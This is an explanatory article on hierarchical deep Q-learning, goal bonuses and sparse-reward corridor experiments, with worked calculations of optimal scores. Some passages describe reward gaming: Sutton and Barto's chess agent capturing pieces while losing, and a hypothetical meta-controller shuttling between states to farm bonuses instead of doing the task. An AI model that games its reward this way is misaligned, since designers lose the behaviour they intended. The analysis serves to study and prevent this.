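# Goal Bonuses in Hierarchical Deep Q-Learning: What Agents Learn in Corridors and Other Sparse-Reward Tasks

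## Reinforcement learning with rare rewards and added bonuses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot, and occasionally receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. This works well when rewards are frequent, but if the only reward comes after a long chain of correct actions, the agent may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from.

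A common remedy for rare rewards is to add smaller rewards for reaching places along the way. Hierarchical deep Q-learning builds these into the agent. An upper level picks subgoals, and a lower level earns a bonus for reaching them. Such bonuses can let an agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't, but they also give part of the agent a goal other than the task. The harm this does depends on the size of the bonus, the discounting of later rewards, and above all which part of the agent receives the bonus.

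### Returns and the Q-learning update

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (a description of its situation), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. In a maze, the state is the agent's cell, an action is a direction, and a policy can be drawn as an arrow in each cell.

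The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of future rewards with the later ones scaled down. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 does the scaling:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 at the start if it arrives on the third step, but about 0.002 if it arrives on the sixtieth. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward on the sixtieth step is worth 0.55.

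Q-learning keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. It estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Once the numbers are right the policy is trivial, since the agent just takes the action with the highest one. To get them right, the agent makes this correction after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

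The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the update moves the old estimate toward the new one.

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through an example with a row of three cells and an exit at each end. Leaving past the third cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. All the estimates start at zero, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ and step size $\eta = 1$. In the first episode (one run from start to finish), the agent wanders until it leaves past the third cell, and the estimate for that move becomes 1. No other estimate changes, because every earlier step led to a state whose values were still zero. In the second episode, the agent steps from the second cell to the third. The reward is 0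 and the highest estimate in the third cell is now 1, so the new estimate is $0 + 1 \times [0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0] = 0.9$. In the third episode, the estimate for stepping from the first cell to the second becomes 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward, here by one cell per episode, but only after the agent has reached the reward once by chance.

A table of Q values works for three cells but is impractical for a video game, where the agent rarely sees the same screen twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the last four frames of the game as input and outputs one Q value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the square of the difference in brackets above.

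Two additions keep training stable, though neither helps the agent find a first reward. The first is a replay memory, which stores the million most recent steps and supplies random batches of 32 to train on. Neighbouring frames are nearly alike, and the agent's current behaviour determines what data it gathers, so without it an agent that currently favours moving left would train mostly on the left-hand side of the screen. Random draws from older experience even this out. The second addition is a fixed target. The network itself produces the fresher estimate in the bracket, so each change to its weights would also move the target. Mnih and colleagues therefore compute the estimate with weights from an earlier iteration, which they hold fixed for a while. Their agent beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

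### Why random exploration fails

Reward is sparse when it is zero for almost every state and action. A standard DQN agent searches for reward with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which it picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Mnih and colleagues started $\epsilon$ at 1 and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames.

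Now take a plain corridor, $n$ steps long. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right, every move works, and the only reward is a 1 at the far right. Suppose each attempt lasts exactly $n$ moves, so that a single wrong one spoils it. All the estimates are zero at first and the agent is in effect tossing coins. The chance of $n$ correct moves in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

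The chance is 1 in 1,024 for ten steps, which is tolerable. It is about 1 in a million for twenty steps and about 1 in a billion billion for sixty.

Without the limit on moves, an agent moving left and right at random would take an expected $n(n+1)$ moves to reach the far end, assuming that a push against the left wall leaves it in place. That is 110 moves for ten steps and 3,660 for sixty, which a computer can simulate quickly. Random exploration therefore fails only when a long corridor is combined with some way of losing progress, such as a time limit, a fatal mistake or an exit close to the start.

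A nearby exit with a small reward makes the problem worse. The agent soon finds this reward and learns, correctly, that moving left earns it. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it then moves right only 5% of the time, and the chance of ten right moves in a row drops from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in ten trillion. Tabular Q-learning is proven to converge to the correct values, given suitably shrinking step sizes, but only if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, as Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. This guarantee is of no practical help in a sixty-step corridor of this kind.

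An agent may learn little from reaching a rare reward once by chance. If it samples uniformly from its replay memory, it is no more likely to draw the rewarded step than any other. With a million stored steps and batches of 32, it draws that step on average once every 31,250 updates.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that $\epsilon$-greedy is useful for local exploration but gives the agent no impetus to visit other regions. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple fix, which is to pick a random action and repeat it for several steps. In the ten-step corridor, a ten-step repeat would succeed half the time. This example overstates how well the method works, because the corridor needs the same action at every step. The method would stop working if the corridor had a few corners.

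### Actions that last several steps

An option is a more flexible way for an agent to persist with a behaviour. It consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Walk to the door" could be an option, and an ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. According to *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards* (2016), options help exploration because they move an agent farther through the state space.

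Q-learning carries over with one change, which is that the discount has to cover the time the option took. If an option $o$ starts in $s$, runs for $\tau$ steps and stops in $s'$, the fresher estimate for $Q(s,o)$ is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} r_\tau + \gamma^\tau \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

If we split the ten-step corridor into two options of five steps each, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, the second option collects the reward on its fifth step, so it is worth $0.9^4 = 0.656$ at the midpoint. The first earns nothing on the way and is worth $0.9^5 \times 0.656 = 0.387$ at the start. That equals $0.9^9$, the value of walking the corridor one step at a time, so splitting the corridor doesn't change the value at the start. Kulkarni and colleagues instead write the update for their upper level with a single factor of $\gamma$ per goal, however many steps the goal took. The start of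 the corridor would then be worth 0.9, and a goal that took fifty steps would be discounted no more than one that took five.

Options do change the search. An agent that already has a "go five cells right" option needs two correct choices instead of ten. But the environment gives no reward at the midpoint, so the agent needs another signal to learn that option. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) notes that an option's policy is usually trained on its own intrinsic reward function. If the agent gets a bonus for reaching the fifth cell, it has a 1-in-32 chance of earning that bonus on each attempt. Once it has learned to get there, it has the same chance of crossing the remaining five cells. The expected wait is then 64 attempts instead of 1,024, plus the time the learning takes.

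This calculation is the main argument for goal bonuses, but it has two limits. It assumes that someone has chosen a subgoal on the way to the reward. It also doesn't require a hierarchy, since a single learner with a bonus at the fifth cell would get the same saving.

### Kinds of bonus, and where to pay them

The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is what the environment gives the agent for doing what the designer wants. An intrinsic reward is any reward that the designer or the agent itself adds to help the agent learn. *Reinforcement Learning* divides intrinsic rewards into knowledge-based rewards, given for learning about the environment, and competence-based rewards, given for achieving goals or mastering skills.

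A novelty bonus is a knowledge-based bonus. In its simplest form, it equals $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. It is therefore 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. When exact counts are impossible, as with camera images, designers often reward prediction error instead, on the theory that a network predicts familiar things well. Both kinds of bonus normally fade as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. The known exception is a source of pure noise, such as television static, which never becomes predictable and can keep an agent watching it. Yuan considers the fading a drawback because the incentive to explore fades with the bonus, but any distortion the bonus caused tends to fade too.

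A goal bonus rewards the agent for reaching a chosen place or condition, even if it has been there before. In the basic version, the bonus is the same size every time. If the bonus draws the agent away from the task, more training alone will not fix the problem.

A designer can add such a bonus in two places. The first is the task reward of a single learner, called a flat agent, whose Q values then each estimate one combined sum. Suppose this agent is ten moves from a task reward of 1, and one move in the other direction is a cell that gives a bonus of 0.5 and ends the attempt. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the task reward is worth 0.387 to the agent and the bonus is worth 0.5, so a perfectly trained agent takes the bonus and never does the task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the task reward is worth 0.914, and the same bonus does not harm the final policy. Whether an added bonus is safe depends on its size,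 its distance and the discount, except for special forms such as potential-based shaping, which provably leave the best policies unchanged.

Alternatively, the designer can split the agent into two levels and give the bonus only to the lower one. The upper level chooses goals and learns from task reward, while the lower level chooses actions and learns only from the goal bonus. Kulkarni and colleagues use this arrangement in their hierarchical deep Q-network (h-DQN), where the upper level is called the meta-controller and the lower level the controller. It derives from feudal reinforcement learning, an older scheme in which keeping the task reward from the lower levels is called reward hiding.

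The split solves the problem in the last example. If the upper level picks the nearby cell as a goal, the lower level goes there and collects its 0.5, but the upper level receives nothing and in time learns to pick the far end instead. However, the lower level's return contains no task reward, so its Q values don't reflect any damage it does to the task on the way to a goal. That damage does lower the upper level's return, and the upper level can respond by choosing a different goal, but it can't specify a different route to the same one. *Reinforcement Learning* accordingly notes that a feudal hierarchy may end up with a worse policy than the best flat one. One could drop the bonus and train both levels on task reward, as some option-learning methods do, but the survey adds that this can work poorly when reward is sparse, which was the original problem.

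Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned against rewarding subgoals in their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning. A chess agent rewarded for taking pieces, they wrote, might find a way to take them even if it lost the game. They thought the reward should convey what the designer wants done, without advice on how to do it. The second edition, published in 2018, repeats the warning for sparse rewards in particular and suggests putting such advice into the agent's initial value estimates. But it also describes experiments showing that an agent with limited time or information can sometimes get closer to the designer's aim by learning from a different reward.

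The chess warning concerns a flat agent that learns from a single sum of rewards and bonuses. In a two-level agent, the upper level gets no reward for capturing a queen, and if the games in which it sets that goal keep ending in defeat, it will learn to set other goals. The lower level, when given that goal, still gets its full bonus even if the capture loses the game.

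## The hierarchical deep Q-network and the six-state corridor

Kulkarni and colleagues tested h-DQN on two tasks, a six-state corridor and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The corridor is small enough that a reader can calculate the best possible score by hand, so it is a good place to see what the goal bonus contributed.

### Two Q-functions and a critic

The two levels of an h-DQN agent make decisions at different rates. The meta-controller picks a goal, and the controller then picks an action at every step until the agent reaches the goal or the episode ends.

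A third component, the internal critic, checks after every action whether the agent has reached the goal, and gives the controller a bonus of 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The critic doesn't learn, and in the corridor it only has to compare the number of the current state with the number of the goal. It gives the same bonus whether or not reaching that goal helps with the task.

Discounting makes the controller's return higher when it reaches its goal sooner. Some other designs penalize the lower level for time directly. In a grid world in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the lower level receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its subgoal.

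Each level has its own Q-function. The controller's, $Q_1(s,a;g)$, estimates the future bonus from taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. The meta-controller's, $Q_2(s,g)$, estimates the future task reward from choosing goal $g$ in state $s$. Training moves each of them toward a target:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_1(s',a';g)$$

$$y_2 = F + \gamma \max_{g'} Q_2(s',g')$$

In the controller's target, $r$ is the critic's bonus and $s'$ is the state one action later. In the meta-controller's target, $F$ is the total task reward received while the controller pursued $g$, and $s'$ is the state in which that pursuit ended, perhaps many actions later. Each function's loss is the same squared difference as in a DQN. Kulkarni and colleagues write out this loss only for $Q_1$ and note that the loss for $Q_2$ follows in the same way.

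Before publication, a conference referee reviewing Kulkarni and colleagues' paper objected to the meta-controller's target, arguing that the rewards inside $F$ needed discounting and that the last term needed a factor of $\gamma^N$ for a goal that took $N$ steps. The published paper keeps the single factor of $\gamma$ and explains that it discounts per goal instead of per action.

The controller uses one Q-function for all goals, with the goal as an extra input, whereas earlier methods often used a separate Q-function for each goal. The stated advantages are that the agent can share what it learns across goals and that the method can handle many goals. Another referee wanted evidence for this, but the corridor experiment can't provide any because the agent used tables there. A table has separate entries for each goal, so nothing the agent learns about reaching one goal carries over directly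 to another.

### The training loop

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The meta-controller chooses a goal $g$ by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, using $Q_2$ and a probability $\epsilon_2$ of a random choice.
2. The controller chooses an action by the same rule, using $Q_1$ for this goal and a probability $\epsilon_{1,g}$.
3. The environment returns a new state and some task reward, usually zero. The critic returns the bonus. The agent adds the task reward to the running total $F$ and stores the step, with its goal and its bonus, in the controller's replay memory.
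4. The agent draws a random batch from each of its two memories and updates both Q-functions.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent reaches the goal or the episode ends. The agent then stores a single record in the meta-controller's memory, consisting of the state where it chose the goal, the goal, the total $F$ and the state where it stopped.
6. If the episode is still running, $F$ goes back to zero and the meta-controller chooses again.

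The two memories hold different kinds of records, and the controller's fills faster. A goal that takes forty actions adds forty records to the controller's memory and one to the meta-controller's. For the Atari game, Kulkarni and colleagues set the controller's memory to hold a million records and the meta-controller's to hold 50,000.

The meta-controller's records can go out of date, because each one shows what happened when the controller pursued a goal with the skill it had at the time. If the controller was still moving at random when the meta-controller began choosing the far end of the corridor, the memory will contain many failures at a goal that the controller can now reach more often. These old failures lower the estimate for that goal until newer records replace them.

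Each goal $g$ has its own random-choice probability, $\epsilon_{1,g}$. It starts at 1, and the paper sets it to 0.1 for any goal that the controller reaches more than 90% of the time, so that the controller explores less on the way to goals it has mastered. The paper also lowers all these probabilities to 0.1 during training.

In the method as described, goals have no time limit. If the meta-controller chose the key in Montezuma's Revenge when no key was left, the controller would keep looking for it until the episode ended. One of the referees asked about this case, and Kulkarni and colleagues list the ability to break off a goal among the things their method still lacks. The problem isn't apparent in the corridor, because an agent that wanders there soon reaches the exit and ends the episode.

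### Whether the target stops at the goal

The controller's target, as printed, has no special case for reaching the goal. A DQN normally drops the term $\gamma \max Q$ when an episode ends, because no reward can follow. Reaching a goal similarly ends the controller's task, so the target there should presumably be just the bonus, 1. The formula instead adds the discounted value of being at the goal while still pursuing it.

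This makes no difference in a table whose entries start at zero. The loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent never stores a step that begins at $g$ with $g$ as its goal. Those entries never change, so the extra term stays at zero.

A neural network could behave differently because it has no separate entry for being at the goal, and its output there depends on what it has learned about nearby states. Suppose it gives the goal the same value $v$ as the state one step before. The target then requires $v = 1 + \gamma v$, so $v = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ instead of the correct 1. The controller might still choose well, since it only compares actions under the same goal and the error could raise all their values by a similar amount. But when the estimates are near 100 and a good move differs from a bad one by about 1, small errors matter more.

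The problem would be worse if the loop continued past the goal, because the controller could then step away and return for another bonus. The printed algorithm prevents this by ending the loop at the goal. Checking whether the original program also cut off the target at the goal would require reading its released source code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the code's address.

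### A corridor where "right" fails half the time

The corridor has six states in a row, $s_1$ to $s_6$. The agent starts in $s_2$, and the episode ends when it enters $s_1$. Choosing left always moves the agent one state left. Choosing right moves it one state right or left with equal probability. The agent gets a reward only on entering $s_1$. The reward is 1 if the agent has visited $s_6$ during the episode and 0.01 otherwise.

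The agent starts next to the exit, and its first attempt to move away has a 50% chance of ending the episode. To earn the full reward, it must reach the far end and then return to the exit.

In the corridor experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues stored the estimates for both levels in tables instead of deep networks. Any of the six states could be chosen as a goal. They compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, which received the task reward but no bonus. They lowered all the exploration probabilities from 1 to 0.1 over 50,000 steps, set the learning rate to 0.00025, and averaged the results over ten runs.

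The Q-learning agent learned to go straight to the exit for a reward of 0.01, and still did so after 200 epochs. The h-DQN agent's average reward was about 0.13. Its meta-controller learned to choose $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$ as goals, and the agent visited the right-hand states more often as training went on.

The fixed exploration schedule mattered because the 90% rule would have failed here. Even a controller that always tries to go right gets from $s_2$ to $s_3$ only half the time, so under the rule alone, the controller would have kept acting completely at random whenever its goal was to the right of the start.

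The referees complained about missing details, such as how long an epoch was and what counted as a step. One also thought 0.13 looked far from the best achievable score.

### The best achievable score

The corridor is a version of an old problem in probability called the gambler's ruin. A gambler with $i$ coins bets one coin at a time, and stops on reaching $N$ coins or going broke. If each bet wins with probability $p$ and loses with probability $q = 1 - p$, the chance of reaching $N$ first is

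$$P = \frac{(q/p)^i - 1}{(q/p)^N - 1}$$

and when $p = q$ it is simply $i/N$. In the corridor, going broke means entering $s_1$. The agent starts one step from $s_1$ and $s_6$ is five steps from it, so $i = 1$ and $N = 5$.

An agent that always tries to go right moves right half the time. It therefore reaches $s_6$ before $s_1$ with probability 1/5. After that the full reward is certain, because the only way out of the corridor is through $s_1$. Its average reward is

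$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 + \tfrac{4}{5} \times 0.01 = 0.208$$

No agent can do better on average, however much it remembers. Before the agent has visited $s_6$, trying to go right in every state gives it the best chance of getting there, and after the visit it cannot increase its reward any further.

The agent in the experiment still took one action in ten at random at the end of training. Half of those random actions are also "right", so an agent that otherwise always goes right chooses it 95% of the time, and moves right with probability 0.475. The ratio $q/p$ is then 1.105, and

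$$P = \frac{1.105 - 1}{1.105^5 - 1} \approx 0.162$$

for an average reward of about 0.17. Choosing one goal in ten at random as well costs very little, since most random goals also lie to the right. It brings the average down to about 0.167.

If every action is random, the agent moves right only a quarter of the time, and $q/p$ is 3. It reaches $s_6$ with probability $(3-1)/(3^5-1) = 2/242$, or once in 121 episodes. A typical random episode lasts about two moves, and the average reward is 0.018.

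The reported average score of 0.13 corresponds to reaching $s_6$ in about 12% of episodes, which is well above the rate for random behaviour but below the 16% that the remaining exploration would allow. An agent that chose right 89% of the time would get the same score. The referee was correct that the result fell short, though the highest possible average score was 0.208, not the maximum episode reward of 1.

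The paper doesn't explain the shortfall. One possible cause is that the tables were still changing when training stopped, since at a learning rate of 0.00025 a table entry needs about 2,800 updates to cover half the distance to its target. The meta-controller may also have made poor choices in the middle of the corridor, where it couldn't tell whether the agent had already been to $s_6$.

### Why Q-learning goes left

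The reward for entering $s_1$ depends on whether the agent has visited $s_6$, but the agent's state includes only its current position. A referee pointed out that Kulkarni and colleagues had confused the state of the environment with what the agent observes, since being in $s_2$ after visiting $s_6$ is different from being there before. Another referee suggested describing the corridor as eleven states: five positions before the visit, then $s_6$, then the same five positions after it.

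Lack of memory does not explain the flat agent's failure, because the best policy here, "always go right," needs none. It assigns one action to each position, so a table with two entries per position can represent it. An agent that keeps following it after visiting $s_6$ still gets back to the exit, though it takes about 30 moves on average instead of 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy is worth about 0.15 at the start, against 0.01 for leaving at once, so discounting can't justify going left either.

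Kulkarni and colleagues present the task as a demonstration of why exploration needs goals. Exploration is part of the difficulty, because a random agent reaches $s_6$ once in 121 episodes. But Q-learning would have trouble even if it reached $s_6$ in every episode, because of where the reward arrives.

All the reward comes on the step from $s_2$ to $s_1$. A table indexed only by position stores a single estimate for that step, the average $R$ of the 1s and 0.01s received there. If the agent goes left from $s_2$, it gets $R$ immediately. If it tries to go right, it either slips left and gets $R$ anyway, or moves to $s_3$. From $s_3$ it can earn a reward only by returning through $s_2$, and the table's estimate of that reward is still $R$, now discounted for the delay because $\gamma$ is below 1. The estimates therefore favour left in every position, no matter how often the agent has been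 to $s_6$. The table can represent the policy "always go right", but this update will never converge to it.

Adding one bit to the agent's state, to record whether it had visited $s_6$, would solve this problem. The table would then have separate values for leaving $s_2$ before and after the visit, and the higher value could spread back through $s_6$ to the start. The agent would still have to wait for enough visits, but that would be the only remaining obstacle.

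A similar confusion appears in a small grid world that Cazorla, in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning in Space Fortress*, used to compare h-DQN with a flat DQN. The grid is a 3 × 3 square with cells numbered row by row. The agent starts in the centre, cell 5, and all moves succeed. The episode ends in the corner cell 1, where the reward is 1 if the agent has been to the opposite corner, cell 9, and 0.1 otherwise. Over five runs, h-DQN learned the best route, which takes six moves. Double DQN, a variant that corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate, took the two-move route for 0.1. The plain DQN often went round in circles.

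Cazorla attributes this to the flat agents' lack of memory, which the thesis considers necessary for the task, but an agent can do the task without it. The route 5, 6, 9, 8, 7, 4, 1 takes six moves and never enters a cell twice, so a fixed action for each cell is enough. The flat agent lacks a stable way to learn that route. If it followed the route for a while, it would come to value cell 4 highly, as the last cell before a reward of 1. But cell 4 is next to the start, so the agent would then go there directly, get 0.1, and lower its estimate again. This may be why Cazorla found that occasional rewards of 1 seemed to make the plain DQN unstable.

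Some tasks require memory. For instance, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Deep Goal Reasoning* (2020) has a corridor in which the agent must visit the far end twice.

### What the bonus added

When the goal is $s_6$, the critic gives the controller the goal bonus as soon as the agent reaches $s_6$, whereas the task reward comes several moves later, at the exit. The bonus depends only on the agent's position and goal, which are both inputs to the controller. Ordinary Q-learning can therefore spread the bonus's value back from $s_6$ to $s_5$, then $s_4$, and so on to the start, and the controller can learn to go right.

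Nearby goals help it get there. The gambler's-ruin formula gives the chance of reaching each goal from $s_2$ before falling out of the exit:

| Goal | Random actions | Always trying to go right |
|---|---|---|
| $s_3$ | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| $s_4$ | 1 in 13 | 1 in 3 |
| $s_5$ | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4 |
| $s_6$ | 1 in 121 | 1 in 5 |

A controller that still moves at random earns the bonus for $s_3$ on a quarter of its attempts, so it learns that goal early. After that, the meta-controller can get the agent to $s_3$ half the time by choosing it as the goal, and the controller can practise reaching $s_4$ from there. The same process then repeats one state further on. From $s_5$, random actions lead to $s_6$ about one time in three.

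The meta-controller gains something too, and this part comes from the hierarchy. Each of its records covers the whole pursuit of a goal, so it can skip over the positions where the agent's history is ambiguous. Suppose it chooses $s_6$ at the start and, on arrival, chooses $s_1$. An agent standing in $s_6$ has by definition visited $s_6$, so going to $s_1$ from there always pays 1. With a controller that goes right whenever the goal is to the right, and $\gamma = 0.99$ per goal, the value of choosing $s_6$ at the start is

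$$0.2 \times 0.99 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.206$$

Choosing $s_1$ at the start gives a reward of 0.01. Like the flat agent, the meta-controller observes only positions, but it can learn the right preference because it only needs to make decisions at $s_2$ and $s_6$. Cazorla's grid works the same way, with one choice in the centre and one in the far corner.

The agent could have represented the same policy without the bonus, and the bonus didn't require a second level. A flat Q-learner with a bonus of 1 for entering $s_6$ would also have had a reason to go right, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bonus would outweigh the incentive to leave early. This agent would stay near the far end collecting bonuses until it slipped all the way back to the exit. Since slipping back is inevitable, its average task reward would match that of "always go right". Kulkarni and colleagues compared an agent that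 had both goals and a hierarchy with an agent that had neither, so the corridor result doesn't show whether the goals or the hierarchy was responsible. The same question comes up for Montezuma's Revenge.

### Longer corridors and other people's code

Sun, Shetty and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the six-state corridor for a class project at Carnegie Mellon University, then made it longer. *Improving DQN and TRPO with Hierarchical Meta-controllers* reports that when both agents used tables on six states, the hierarchical agent learned and the flat one didn't, as in the original paper. The hierarchical agent had 36 table entries for choosing goals and 72 for choosing actions.

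When Sun and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks, however, the flat agent could learn the six-state corridor too. They attributed this to networks being more expressive. That can't be the explanation if both flat agents received only their position as input, because a table with an entry for every position and action can already hold any values that a network could compute from that input. The discount may have contributed. Sun and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for the hierarchical tables, and if the flat agents had the same setting, delaying the reward would not have lowered its value. Left and right would then have equal values in the argument above, and the agent's choice between them would depend on small errors in the estimates.

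The gap between the two network agents reappeared in longer corridors. With eight states, the flat DQN earned some of the larger rewards, but the hierarchical one eventually overtook it. With ten, the flat DQN almost never earned the full reward, even after 20,000 episodes, probably because random exploration so rarely reaches the far end. By the formula, if "right" still fails half the time, a random agent gets there once in 1,093 episodes with eight states and once in 9,841 with ten, or about eighteen times and two times in 20,000 episodes.

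Sun and colleagues describe the optimal reward in this environment as 1, which is the most an agent can get in one episode. The agent's average reward across episodes can't exceed 0.208 with six states, 0.151 with eight or 0.12 with ten, so a learning curve that levels off near 0.15 in the eight-state corridor would be close to the maximum.

Other attempts to reproduce the experiment are less informative. According to the notes to one public repository, *h-DQN*, the corridor and both agents are finished, but the author hasn't yet managed to replicate the results. Another, *pytorch-hDQN*, covers only the corridor, with Q-learning and h-DQN, and its environment comes from an earlier reimplementation. Any mistake in that environment would carry over, so agreement between the two programs would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

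### Keeping the two rewards apart

To see why it matters that only the controller gets the bonus, suppose that the meta-controller received it as well. It could then choose $s_3$, then $s_2$, then $s_3$ again, and so on. Each trip to $s_3$ succeeds half the time and pays 1, and each trip back to $s_2$ is certain and pays another 1. If $V$ is the value of this routine at the start, with no discounting, then

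$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + V) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01$$

which gives $V = 2.01$. That is almost ten times the 0.208 available from doing the task properly, and the agent would never have to go near $s_6$. With the two rewards separated, the meta-controller gets nothing for going back and forth. All it sees is that the routine eventually ends in 0.01.

The separation also makes the size of the bonus unimportant in principle. If the critic gave a bonus of 100 instead of 1, every correct value in the controller's table would be 100 times as large, and the best action in each state would stay the same. The meta-controller's estimates wouldn't change, because $F$ doesn't include the bonus.

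The bonus still affects the task through the controller's behaviour. If the controller never learns to reach $s_6$, the meta-controller can't earn the full reward by choosing it. In the corridor, the controller can't reach $s_6$ in a way that reduces the reward, because there is only one route and the quickest way along it is also the best for the task.

### When every state is a goal

Every state in the corridor experiment is a possible goal, and the agent isn't told that $s_6$ is special. Some of these goals are useless or counterproductive. If the meta-controller chooses $s_1$ at the start, the controller goes straight to the exit and collects its bonus for getting there. If the meta-controller chooses the state that the agent is already in, the loop ends before the controller acts, and the meta-controller has to choose again.

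Bad goals cost the agent time, but the meta-controller can learn to avoid them because they bring in little task reward. They also do less harm to exploration than one might expect. Suppose that the controller can already pursue any goal as well as possible, and the meta-controller still picks goals completely at random. Writing $h_k$ for the chance of reaching $s_6$ from $s_k$ before the exit, one gets an equation for each starting state. For $s_2$ it is

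$$h_2 = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{3}h_4 + \tfrac{1}{4}h_5 + \tfrac{1}{5}\right)$$

The five possible goals other than $s_2$ itself are equally likely, and the fractions in the bracket are the chances of reaching $s_3$, $s_4$, $s_5$ and $s_6$. The goal $s_1$ contributes nothing. Solving this together with the equations for the other states gives $h_2 \approx 0.081$, or about one episode in twelve, compared with one in 121 for random actions. Once the controller is competent, choosing goals at random is therefore about ten times as effective as choosing actions at random, even though most of the goals are not useful.

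The calculation also helps to explain why the trained meta-controller chose $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$ rather than always $s_6$. An agent sent directly to $s_6$ reaches it one time in five. An agent sent to $s_4$ first reaches it one time in three, and from there reaches $s_6$ three times in five, so its overall chance of reaching $s_6$ is also one in five. Stopping at $s_5$ first gives the same result. As long as the next goal is further right, the task reward gives the meta-controller almost no reason to prefer one of these goals to another, apart from the small discount for each extra goal.

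In Cazorla's grid, where moves never fail, the meta-controller did narrow its choice of goals. All nine cells were available, but by the end of training it used only cells 9 and 1. It chose goals at random until the controller could reach every goal at a required rate, and only then began to favour those with higher estimates. This precaution is sensible in a grid where every cell is reachable, but in the six-state corridor a high threshold would keep the meta-controller choosing at random forever, since even a perfect controller usually fails to reach $s_6$ from the start.

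Making every state a goal takes more memory and training as the task grows. With $n$ states and two actions, the meta-controller's table has $n^2$ entries and the controller's has $2n^2$. That is 36 and 72 for this corridor, but 3,600 and 7,200 for one with sixty states, and the controller has to practice each of the sixty goals separately. When the states are video-game screens, there are far too many to make each one a goal, so the designer has to supply a short list of goals instead. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for Montezuma's Revenge, where the goals were objects on the screen such as ladders, doors and the key.

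## Two further corridors: one needing two visits, one with sixty states

In the six-state corridor, the meta-controller could choose good goals from the agent's position alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Deep Goal Reasoning* describes a corridor where the position isn't enough.

This corridor has seven states, $s_0$ to $s_6$. The agent starts in the middle, every move succeeds, and the episode ends at the exit, $s_0$. The agent gets a reward of 1 on leaving if it has entered $s_6$ at least twice, and 0.01 otherwise. Pushing against the end wall doesn't count as another visit, so the agent has to step back to $s_5$ and return. The shortest successful route takes 11 moves. An agent still in the corridor after 20 moves gets nothing.

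### Two goals for one state

Once it stops exploring, an h-DQN meta-controller is a fixed rule that assigns one goal to each state. To earn the full reward, it would have to choose these goals:

| Where the agent is | Goal it needs |
|---|---|
| $s_3$, at the start | $s_6$ |
| $s_6$, on the first visit | $s_5$ |
| $s_5$ | $s_6$ |
| $s_6$, on the second visit | $s_0$ |

The meta-controller receives the same input on both visits to $s_6$, so whatever rule it follows, it must choose the same goal both times. If it chooses $s_0$, the agent leaves after one visit and gets 0.01. If it chooses $s_5$, the agent shuttles between $s_5$ and $s_6$ until time runs out. Choosing $s_2$ or $s_4$ only makes the loop longer.

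The paper proves a general version of this with formal grammars. It writes each episode as a string of alternating states and goals, such as $s_3 g_6 s_6 g_0 s_0$, where $g_6$ is the goal of reaching $s_6$. A memoryless meta-controller corresponds to a grammar with exactly one rule for the goal that follows each state. Such a grammar can't produce a string in which two different goals follow the same state, but the successful string must contain both $s_6 g_5$ and $s_6 g_0$.

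A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs, doesn't have this limitation. In the corresponding grammar, the choice of goal can also depend on earlier states. Since a recurrent meta-controller can ignore its memory, it can produce every sequence that a memoryless one can, plus some others. For the corridor, it is enough to remember where the agent was when the meta-controller last chose a goal. If that was $s_3$, the agent should step back from $s_6$, and if it was $s_5$, the agent should leave.

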